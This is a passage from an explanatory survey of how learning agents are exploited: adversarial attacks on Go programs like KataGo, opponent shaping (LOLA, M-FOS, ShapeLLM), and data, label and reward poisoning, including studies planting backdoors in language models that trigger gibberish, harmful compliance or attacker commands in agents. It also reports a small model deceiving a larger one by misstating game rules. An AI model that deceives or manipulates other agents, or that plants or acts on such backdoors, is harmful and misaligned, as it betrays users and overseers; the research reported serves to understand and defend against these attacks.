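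If the convolutional design had caused the flaw, switching to a transformer should have helped more. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

Their results also show why defenders are at a disadvantage. In the iterated training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, and a defender has to find many attacks in advance because an opponent needs only one that still works. Methods that find weaknesses with less computation would help the defender most. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for varied game situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an attacker.

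### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

The KataGo project was still correcting blind spots in 2025. Its page *Extra Networks* recommends a privately trained network as roughly equal to or slightly stronger than the official ones in normal games, but warns that this network may lag behind on fixes for particular misjudgements. Even someone choosing among versions of one program therefore has to consider strength in normal games and resistance to attack separately.

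In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which cites the Yonhap news agency. Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. In the deciding game Shin avoided complicated fights, built up territory steadily and won by 11.5 points. He won through good conventional play with a handicap, not an adversarial attack, so the result is some evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength.

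In August the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke described a method, discovered by pitting very weak programs against strong ones, in which the player plays chaotically, draws the program into following, and wears it down. Ke said this worked even when the program had a nine-stone handicap in its favour, which matches what Wang and colleagues' expert had done. Ke also claimed that the trick would have guaranteed a win in 2017 against AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Ke that year, but nobody has tested this. Ke's remarks do not establish how the latest KataGo network would fare against a freshly trained attacker.

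### Choosing the cases where a metric misleads

Manheim describes adversarial optimisation with two models that help explain what the Go attackers did. In the first, adversarial goal poisoning, the victim wants a high x but sees only a score X, which equals x plus random noise whose amount depends on another quantity, y. The opponent wants x to be low, sees both X and y, and steers the victim towards cases where the score is unreliable.

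For example, suppose a buyer chooses the highest-scoring of ten goods. Their true values x vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of σ. The highest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the winning score averages 1.54 × √(1 + σ²). The true value of the chosen good averages only 1.54 / √(1 + σ²).

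| Noise σ | Average winning score | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 4.87 | 0.49 |

A seller that knows which goods are hard to judge can fill the list with them, without falsifying any score. The buyer's score nearly triples, while what it actually gets falls by about two thirds. A buyer that knew the noise level could divide each score by 1 + σ² and would not be disappointed, but it would still have to choose from goods that are hard to judge.

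KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning serves as the score. The estimate is very accurate in most positions, but the ring attacker steered the game into positions where it was badly wrong. KataGo helped create those positions by choosing the moves it rated highest.

In the second model, adversarial optimisation theft, the opponent exploits the victim's own choices. The victim's metric is its goal plus an irrelevant factor X. The opponent sees this metric and then optimises its own goal multiplied by X. Suppose X is equally often +1 and −1, and is independent of the opponent's goal. Increasing the opponent's metric then raises its goal when X is +1 and lowers it by the same amount when X is −1, so the average gain is zero. But the victim favours states with a high X. If 90 per cent of the states it selects have X = +1, each unit increase in the opponent's metric raises the opponent's goal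 by an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Manheim calls the opponent's metric purely parasitic, since it is useless without the victim's selection.

The American energy company Enron planned around a known optimiser. Manheim notes that some electricity markets set production and prices with an algorithm whose criteria are public. An owner of power plants or power lines can schedule maintenance so that the algorithm produces favourable prices, and Enron did this legally.

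### Does greater capability remove such weaknesses?

A strong program should be hard to exploit, because stronger players make fewer mistakes and self-play should expose the ones that an opponent could exploit. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that, in games like Go, players increasingly fall into a simple ranking as skill rises. If so, an attacker that loses to amateurs should have no chance against a program that beats professionals.

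This expectation failed badly in Go. KataGo was far above human level and had trained in an inherently adversarial game, but its years of excellent results against ordinary opponents provided little evidence about its worst-case performance. It had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these flaws before they did.

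Manheim expects simple agents to fall victim to agents that model their opponents more accurately. In Go, the accuracy of the model mattered more than the simplicity of the victim. KataGo was by far the better player, but it predicted its attacker's moves as if it were playing itself, while the attacker could use KataGo's own network to model KataGo.

More search lowered the attackers' win rates, and the defended networks took more computing power to beat. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Both groups point to methods that aim more directly at equilibrium or train with a varied population of opponents. Such methods have produced programs that beat professional poker players and play the board game Stratego well, though success against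 people does not prove that these programs have low exploitability.

The Go evidence therefore counts against relying on capability alone, at least for systems that learn mainly by playing themselves. It is weaker evidence about language-model agents, which learn from far more varied material and can read a warning about a known trick, whereas KataGo can learn only from examples. A warning might generalise better than examples, but it would still cover only the tricks that somebody had already found.

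All these attacks also depended on the victim staying the same while the attacker practised. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim during use, so that an exploit stops working soon after it appears. But if the victim learns from its opponents, they gain some influence over what it learns.

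## Steering what another agent learns through ordinary play

When an agent learns from its opponents' moves, the opponents can choose moves that influence what it learns as well as the reward they receive. This is called opponent shaping, or strategic teaching in economics. Every move is legal, and the learner observes each one correctly. The sellers in the pricing simulations also influenced what their rivals learned, but unintentionally.

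### A lesson that halves the learner's payoff

In the following game, the teacher chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. The teacher's payoff comes first.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Teacher plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The teacher earns 1 more from playing up than down, whatever the learner does, and the learner's best response to up is left. Up-left is therefore the only equilibrium, and each player earns 1 there.

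Suppose the learner uses fictitious play, so it responds to how often the teacher has played each action. If the teacher plays down with probability d, the learner earns an average of 1 − d from left and d from right. Once d is above one half, the learner settles on right, and the teacher earns an average of 3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d. With d slightly above one half, the payoffs are about 2.5 for the teacher and 0.5 for the learner.

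The teacher loses out at first. If the two have already played up-left for 100 rounds, the teacher must play down about 100 times in a row, earning nothing, before the learner switches. After that, the teacher can alternate between up and down and average 2.5 per round. That is 1.5 more than it earned from up-left, so it makes up the loss in about 67 rounds.

The learner correctly forecasts that the teacher will play down about half the time, but it wrongly assumes that its own choices cannot change that frequency. If the learner kept playing left, the teacher would do better to go back to up. The teacher's influence need not harm the learner. A teacher that always played down would earn 2 and leave the learner with 1, the same as in equilibrium. The learner is worse off because the teacher plays up as often as it can without driving the learner back to left.

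### The value of commitment

The figure of 2.5 is the game's Stackelberg value, which is the most a leader can earn by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, if the follower plays a best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour. A teacher in a repeated game doesn't announce its commitment, but the learner discovers it from play.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a teacher can average as close to the Stackelberg value as it likes against any no-regret learner, without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. The result holds if the game is long enough and none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated.

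The worked game illustrates the proof. Under the bound given earlier, a no-regret learner with two actions can have an expected regret of at most about 59 after 10,000 rounds. If the teacher plays down 55 per cent of the time, each choice of left lowers the learner's payoff by 0.1 on average, so the learner can choose left in at most about 590 rounds. The teacher earns 2.45 per round when the learner plays right and 0.45 when it plays left, which guarantees the teacher an average of at least 2.33. If the teacher plays down only 51 per cent of the time, each choice of left lowers the learner's payoff by just 0.02. The bound then allows about 2,900 rounds of left, and the teacher's guarantee drops to 1.9, so a teacher that plays down this rarely needs a longer game to guarantee a high average.

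Deng and colleagues also found three cases in which the teacher cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run. The first is a constant-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. The second is a learner with only two actions, as in the worked game, where the limit is therefore 2.5. The third is a learner with no swap regret. Swap regret measures how much more a learner would have earned by replacing every use of each action with the best single substitute for that action.

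Many standard no-regret algorithms, including the exponential-weights method described earlier, lack this stronger property. They are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Deng and colleagues gave a game in which a teacher can push such a learner further. The version below is theirs with one number filled in.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
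|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. But suppose the teacher plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500. During the first half, the learner settles on left, whose total rises to 50, while the total for middle falls to −500. In the second half, left loses its lead after 50 rounds and the learner moves to right, whose total is 0. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but its total stays negative until the end. The teacher collects 2 in each of those last 450 or so rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

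The learner finishes with a total payoff of about 0 and no regret, because no single action would have earned more over all 1,000 rounds. Its swap regret is about 450, the amount it would have gained by playing middle every time it played right. The payoffs in the first 500 rounds were all true, but they made a good action look terrible.

### Why players would rather teach than learn

The earlier results on uncoupled learning concern whether rules that ignore the other players' payoffs can lead everyone to equilibrium. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) examines whether a player would want to follow such a rule if the others did. In Schipper's example, the equilibrium pays each player 13. One of the teacher's two actions is always better for it than the other, but by steadily playing the worse one, the teacher leads the learner to an outcome that pays the teacher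 15 and the learner 7.

The learner cannot detect the trick because its rule does not use the teacher's payoffs, and an opponent for whom that action really was better would play in exactly the same way. A rule that leads to equilibrium in every game must adapt to that opponent, so it also adapts to the teacher. Schipper concludes that no uncoupled rule that reaches equilibrium in all games is a best response to itself. The exceptions are narrow classes of games, such as those where one outcome is best for everybody.

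Schipper compares this to a 1989 result on reputation by Fudenberg and Levine. A patient player who meets a series of short-lived opponents can earn nearly its Stackelberg payoff if those opponents think it might always play its Stackelberg strategy. The learner's ignorance of the teacher's payoffs has the same effect as those opponents' uncertainty about the patient player.

A teacher still needs knowledge to succeed. If it knows both players' payoffs, it can compute the Stackelberg strategy efficiently, but finding the best sequence of moves is much harder. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence in every game, even when it knows a mean-based learner's exact rule. This is a worst-case result, so it gives a learner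 little protection in games as simple as the two above.

A teacher that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to discover them through play. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) showed that the teacher cannot learn to reach the Stackelberg outcome against a general no-regret learner, but can under further assumptions about the learner's algorithm. Steering several learners is also harder than steering one. In a counterexample from *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), a teacher facing two learners earns less than its Stackelberg value.

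### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

The teachers so far follow a plan that somebody worked out in advance. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built a learning rule, LOLA, that finds ways to influence an opponent by itself. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine each agent's policy, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. A naive learner changes its own numbers in the direction that raises its reward fastest, so the opponent's next step is

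Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η is the step size. A LOLA agent tries to maximise its reward after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can calculate how a change in its own policy would alter what its opponent learns next. For small steps, the resulting rule is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ is the LOLA agent's own step size. Without the last term, this is naive learning. The last term multiplies how much the agent gains from a change in its opponent's policy by how much the agent can affect that change.

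In the worked game, let d be the probability that the teacher plays down and r the probability that the learner plays right. The teacher's payoff simplifies to 1 + 2r − d and the learner's to 1 − d − r + 2dr. A naive teacher treats r as fixed, so it drifts towards up, because each unit of d lowers its payoff by 1. But the learner's next step changes r by η(2d − 1), so each unit of d also raises r by 2η, which adds 4η to the teacher's payoff. LOLA includes this effect and therefore changes d in proportion to 4η − 1, which moves the teacher towards down if η is above one quarter.

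If the learner takes smaller steps, LOLA also drifts towards up, even though patient teaching would earn more, because it counts only the effect of the next step and not the benefit that builds up over many. It also doesn't find the most profitable mixture. Once d starts to rise, the rule pushes it all the way to 1, where the teacher earns 2 and the learner 1.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners usually ended in mutual defection, while two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues also found that each agent gained by switching from naive learning to LOLA. In a tournament against several other learning algorithms, LOLA had the highest average score in this game.

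LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner with a known step size and reward function. The basic version also reads the opponent's policy parameters directly. Foerster and colleagues tested another version that estimates these parameters from the opponent's behaviour, and its agents still learned to cooperate.

### When both agents try to shape

Two LOLA agents each treat the other as a naive learner, and both are wrong. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, showed what can happen with a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. They push with forces x and y, and each wants to minimise a loss:

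L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but both suffer if their pushes conflict. Naive learners stop changing when x + y = 1. If they share the effort equally, each pushes with force 0.5 and has a loss of 0.

Starting from the same point with a step size of 0.1, two LOLA riders each move to a force of about 0.67, and both losses rise to about 0.44. Each rider pushes harder because LOLA predicts that the other will ease off in response. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". Their remedy, stable opponent shaping, reduces the shaping term when it conflicts with a more stable learning rule. It still learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, as LOLA does, and did better than LOLA in the tandem game.

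The damage can be severe, as in the version of chicken used in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022). Two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other earns 1. If neither swerves, both lose 100. LOLA earned 0.94 against a naive learner by going straight until the learner gave way, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 each.

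A natural fix is for each agent to model the other as a shaper too, but this creates an infinite regress, because the other shaper is also modelling a shaper. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found that calculating ever higher levels of this regress does not always converge, even in simple games. They trained a pair of update rules to be consistent, meaning that each correctly anticipates the other's next step. These rules worked over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. But Willi and colleagues also proved that consistent rules can still push agents away from stable outcomes, so correct models of each other's learning are not enough to make mutual shaping safe. Researchers had previously blamed this failure on LOLA's false assumption.

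### Shaping without the learning rule

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, needs no model of the opponent's learning rule because it treats the opponent's entire training as one larger game. Each move in that game is a choice of policy for a whole episode of the underlying game, after which the opponent updates by its own rule. The shaper uses ordinary reinforcement learning to increase its total reward over all the episodes. It has to practise on many fresh opponents, but it can learn to accept losses in early episodes for gains much later.

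They tested it on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
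| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated often. It then alternated between defecting and a less harsh policy, and the learner's updates always lagged behind. The learner ended up with less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. The result against LOLA is less robust, because only one of the two training methods Lu and colleagues tried produced a policy that exploited it. In these small games, M-FOS had access to its opponent's current policy, but not to how the opponent would update it.

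M-FOS learned a form of extortion when it played an opponent that always found the best response to M-FOS's next policy. Press and Dyson described this type of strategy in 2012. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Suppose an extorter always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 now and gains about 2.1 on average in the next round, so a patient partner should always cooperate. The partner then averages about 2.1 per round and the extorter about 3.3. As the extorter lowers the probability towards one third, its own average payoff rises towards 3.67 and its partner's falls towards 1. Below one third, the partner does better by defecting.

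Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) simplified M-FOS in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. They argue that a shaper needs to remember both what has happened in the current episode, so that it can reward or punish, and how the opponent has changed between episodes. M-FOS uses separate networks for the two kinds of memory, while their method, Shaper, uses one network whose memory carries over between episodes.

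Shaper helped its partner in one grid game and hurt it in another. In a prisoner's dilemma that agents play by moving around a grid, Shaper earned 22.4 per episode and its naive partner earned 21.5, whereas baselines without shaping earned about 6. In a game where agents collect coins on a grid, Shaper earned 4.6 and its partner lost 3.4. Khan and colleagues warn that very simple strategies can shape opponents in the coin game, so it is a weak test.

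### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted these methods to language models. Their algorithm, ShapeLLM, put both kinds of memory into the shaper's prompt: the players' last moves and a count of how often each combination of moves had occurred. The opponent saw only the game's description and the last moves. It updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes and tried to maximise its total reward over all of them.

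Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters. After training, each pair played 100 test games. The table shows payoffs per round, averaged over five training runs with a shaper and five or ten without one.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
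| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper almost always defected while its opponent almost always cooperated. This goes beyond extortion, which must leave the partner at least as well off as it would be under mutual defection. The opponent could have raised its payoff from 0.10 to about 1 by defecting. According to Garcia Segura and colleagues, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep its opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. One possible reason the opponent did not recover is that it rarely tried defection.

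The matching pennies result also depends on a weak learner. The opponent could have cut its average loss to zero by tossing a coin, and a no-regret learner could not keep losing 0.99 per round. The opponent showed heads and tails about equally often, so its frequencies looked like an equilibrium, but the shaper could predict nearly every move. In chicken, two naive learners always settled on one player going straight and the other swerving, and chance decided which. The shaper consistently made its opponent swerve.

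Shaping can benefit both agents, as it did in the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone for a smaller payoff. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares. With a shaper, every run ended with both hunting stag, and both players' payoffs tripled. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. Its opponent, whose payoffs were unchanged, then earned 2.86 instead of 1. Whether shaping helped or harmed the other agent thus depended on the shaper's goal.

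Giving one agent the longer record without the shaper's training schedule did not produce these effects. The shaper succeeded whether its opponents started out more or less cooperative. The study covers only one small model and games with two players and two actions. The agents could not talk to each other, but being able to might have made steering easier or given the victim a way to object.

### Larger models and learning within a conversation

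The closest experiments with larger language models test a slightly different danger. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), two agents play a game in which they divide coins worth 10 each to one agent and 1 each to the other. They exchange messages before proposing a split, and both do best over time if they are honest and let whoever values the coins more take them.

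Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model with fixed weights that ran with little reasoning. The small model learned to exploit the large one, partly by misstating the rules, such as by claiming that scissors beat rock. These false claims go beyond ordinary play. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

An agent with fixed weights can still adapt by responding to what happened earlier in the same interaction. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues studied this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), using the repeated prisoner's dilemma and small networks rather than full language models. They first trained an agent against many random strategies until it could work out which one it faced and find a good response within 100 rounds. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against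 it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt.

When two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. Agents also learned to cooperate if they played half their training games with one another and half with random strategies. But if the agents were told at the start whom they faced, they fell into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues conclude that having to infer the opponent's strategy made the agents adaptable, which exposed them to the pressure that produced cooperation. They expect the same mechanism to carry over to large language models but did not test any.

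### Defences

A learner with no swap regret is safe from the trick in the three-column game, because middle beats right in the rounds where the trick has the learner play right, and that would give it swap regret. It isn't safe in the two-column game, where a learner that plays right against a teacher who plays down 51 per cent of the time has no regret of either kind but earns only about half its equilibrium payoff. Low swap regret can even help the teacher. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite a result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli that in some games, a teacher can quickly find its Stackelberg strategy against a learner with no swap regret, but needs exponentially many rounds against a mean-based one.

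A learner that recognises the teaching can resist it. Suppose it plays right only while the teacher always plays down, and otherwise plays left. The teacher then earns 2 per round by complying and at most 1 in the long run by not complying, while the learner gets 1 if the teacher plays either pure action. The learner loses little by holding out. Against a teacher who plays down 51 per cent of the time, left earns it 0.49 instead of 0.51, while the teacher's payoff falls from 2.49 to 0.49. But a teacher that also refuses to give way can prolong the standoff, as the two LOLA agents did in chicken. And a learner that doesn't know the teacher's payoffs may think an opponent is trying to steer it when the opponent has other good reasons for its play.

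Piche and colleagues trained agents to respond this way in general. Their method, Advantage Alignment, encourages actions that help the other agent when the learner has recently done well, and actions that hurt it when the learner has done badly. In the coin-splitting game, greedy agents earned 50.6 against unconditional cooperators, who got 17.5. Against agents trained with Advantage Alignment, the greedy agents earned 30.0 and the trained agents got 26.2. When Piche and colleagues froze the trained agents and trained an opponent to beat them, the opponent learned to cooperate. The defence is not fully reliable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and an attempt with another model family failed.

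The simplest defence is to stop learning from opponents, but they can then learn to exploit the fixed strategy. GPT-OSS-120B lost even though its weights were frozen, and the agent that Weis and colleagues froze was vulnerable because it still adapted during play. A middle option is to pool experience from many partners before updating. If a learner in the two-column game meets 100 partners equally often and responds to their combined play, one teacher that always plays down changes the frequency of down by only one percentage point. The other 99 partners still play up, so the learner stays with left and the teacher earns nothing. However, pooling also makes the learner slower to adapt to a partner that really is different, and it protects the learner only while most of its partners are not trying to teach it the same response.

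## Manipulating another agent's data or reward

A manipulator interferes with the evidence a learner receives or with the machinery that learns from it. This differs from teaching a learner through ordinary play, where the evidence is true, and from exploiting a fixed strategy, where there is no learning to influence. Manheim calls interference with the evidence input spoofing and filtering, and interference with the learning machinery goal co-option. Each kind breaks a different assumption in the victim's model.

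| What the manipulator controls | What it does | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| False evidence (spoofing) | Adds reports of things that did not happen | Every report comes from the process the learner is studying |
| Selective evidence (filtering) | Hides some true reports | A report's content does not affect whether it arrives |
| Reward, labels or machinery (goal co-option) | Changes what the learner optimises, or what happens to its choices | The reward stands for the goal, and the chosen action takes effect |

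### False reports and hidden reports

Suppose a learner estimates a supplier's delivery time by averaging 100 honest reports, which follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 2. A manipulator adds five false reports of 50 days, which raises the mean to (1,000 + 250)/105, or about 11.9 days. The median, the middle report when they are sorted, rises only to about 10.1 days. Five false reports of 5,000 days would raise the mean to about 248 days but move the median no further, because the median depends only on how many reports lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are.

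A manipulator that expects the learner to use a median can choose less conspicuous numbers, or hide true reports instead.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 100 honest reports | 10 | 10 |
| The same, plus five false reports of 50 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| The same, plus thirty false reports of 12 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| The honest reports without the lowest 20 | 10.7 | 10.5 |

Thirty false reports of the value 12 fall within the normal range, and they shift the median more than the mean. Once false reports outnumber honest ones, the manipulator can set the median to any value. This is a danger where one party can easily pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

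In the last row, every report that reaches the learner is true, so checking the reports one by one would find nothing wrong. Manheim notes that filtering can have a similar effect to spoofing in systems where nobody can produce arbitrary false data. Filtering is often weaker, because the manipulator can only choose among reports that honest sources made. To raise the mean to 11.9 by filtering alone, the manipulator would have to hide the lowest 59 reports.

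A learner can guard against filtering if it knows how many reports to expect. Suppose it knows that 20 of the 100 reports are missing and that every delivery takes between 0 and 20 days. The true average must then lie between about 8.6 and 12.6 days. A learner that does not know about the missing reports has no reason to doubt its estimate of 10.7 days.

A learner that chooses its own data usually looks where it expects to learn most, so a manipulator can attract it with a source that seems informative. Manheim gives the example of honeypots, decoys whose contents differ systematically from what the learner would find elsewhere.

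### Orders, reviews and prices

Financial exchanges publish unmatched buy and sell orders, which trading programs use to predict prices. A spoofer posts orders that it intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. Suppose a program measures demand by the share of unmatched orders that are offers to buy. With 500 orders on each side, the share is 50 per cent. If a spoofer adds 500 false offers to buy, the share rises to 67 per cent, and the spoofer pays nothing for them if it cancels in time. The program wrongly treats every order as a genuine offer to trade. Spoofing is illegal, but Manheim cites allegations that it happens in high-frequency trading.

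The program could instead learn from completed trades, which are more expensive to fake. But traders can hide deals from others by making them in private venues known as dark pools. Public trades are therefore a selected sample, and a program that treats them as complete can be manipulated by filtering.

Manheim's other examples are more ordinary. A business can post false reviews of itself or discourage reviews from the customers most likely to complain. Two readers of Eisen's post about the book on flies suggested that shoppers could use false quotes to get discounts from badly built pricing programs that follow other quoted prices.

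### Backdoors and clean data

More honest data usually dilutes false reports. If the learner in the delivery example had 10,000 honest reports, five false reports of 50 each would raise the mean by only 0.02. Earlier research on language models similarly assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption, poisoning them would require more false documents.

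Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, planting 100, 250 or 500 false documents in each model's training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

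A hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training on selected examples. In that case the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

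One likely reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so only the false documents provide evidence about what should follow it. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they do not contain the trigger either. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the error concerns a situation that does not normally arise.

In its account of the study, Anthropic warns that producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant.

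Two 2026 studies tested whether later training removes backdoors and got different results. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after training on clean human preference data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor earlier, in the raw pretraining text, that was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command. They then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

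With a trigger that could occur in ordinary requests, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The rate was 51.9 per cent for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent for the one with 0.6 billion. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so testing their abilities would not have revealed the poisoning.

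The false text in these attacks made up 0.1 per cent of the total, or about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. The 250-document result therefore does not show how few documents it takes to make an agent act harmfully. The rise with model size is a greater concern, although all three models were small by current standards. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security report, treats poisoned datasets and model files as a practical threat to coding agents.

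### Changed labels, rewards and actions

In goal co-option, an attacker changes what counts as success, so a learner can process its data perfectly and still learn the wrong thing. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the basic case, in which an agent without a defence optimises the altered reward as if it were the true one and so adopts the policy the attacker chose.

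An agent can also alter another agent's rewards less directly, by changing the labels that determine them. Developers often train language models on comparisons in which a person or another model marks the better of two responses. A reward model learns to predict these marks and then supplies the reward for further training. Suppose raters prefer polite responses to rude ones 80 per cent of the time. If a manipulator swaps a random 10 per cent of the labels, the polite response is still marked as better 74 per cent of the time. The manipulator would have to swap more than half the labels at random to reverse the overall preference.

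A targeted change requires swapping far fewer labels. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons concern one topic, swapping those 100 makes raters seem to prefer rudeness 80 per cent of the time on that topic, while the other 99 per cent of the labels remain correct. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* poisoned a reward model this way, swapping labels only where the prompt contained a trigger. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies defences for a related method that trains directly on the comparisons.

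A manipulator can also intercept an agent's actions. Suppose player 2 always shows heads in matching pennies, so player 1 should do the same. If a manipulator secretly turns over player 1's coin every time, player 1 loses when it chooses heads and wins when it chooses tails. It learns to choose tails, and will lose every round once the manipulator stops. The rewards were accurate, but player 1 credited them to the wrong actions.

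*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies attackers that interfere while several agents are learning. It shows that attacks that change only rewards or only actions are limited, and presents a method that changes both and succeeds efficiently.

### Installing an equilibrium

With several learners, a manipulator can choose rewards that coordinate their responses. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn from a record of past play without playing further. The attacker changes the recorded rewards before the agents see them. It tries to make one action dominant for each agent, meaning best whatever the others do, while changing the rewards as little as possible.

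The game below comes from their paper.

| | Player 2's first action | Player 2's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's first action | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1's second action | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first action earns each player 1 more than the second, whatever the other player does. Suppose an attacker lowers every recorded reward for the first action by 1.1, so that 3 becomes 1.9 and 1 becomes −0.1. The second action now looks better by 0.1 in every case. Each player can reach this conclusion from its own recorded rewards alone. Both players then choose the second action, and each actually earns 0 instead of 3. The attacker does not need to know the players' learning algorithms in detail, provided they choose a dominant action when they find one.

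The same change could help the players in the prisoner's dilemma. Lowering every recorded reward for defection by 1.1 makes cooperation look dominant, and each player then earns 3 instead of 1. The 2022 paper acknowledges that a benevolent party could use its method this way.

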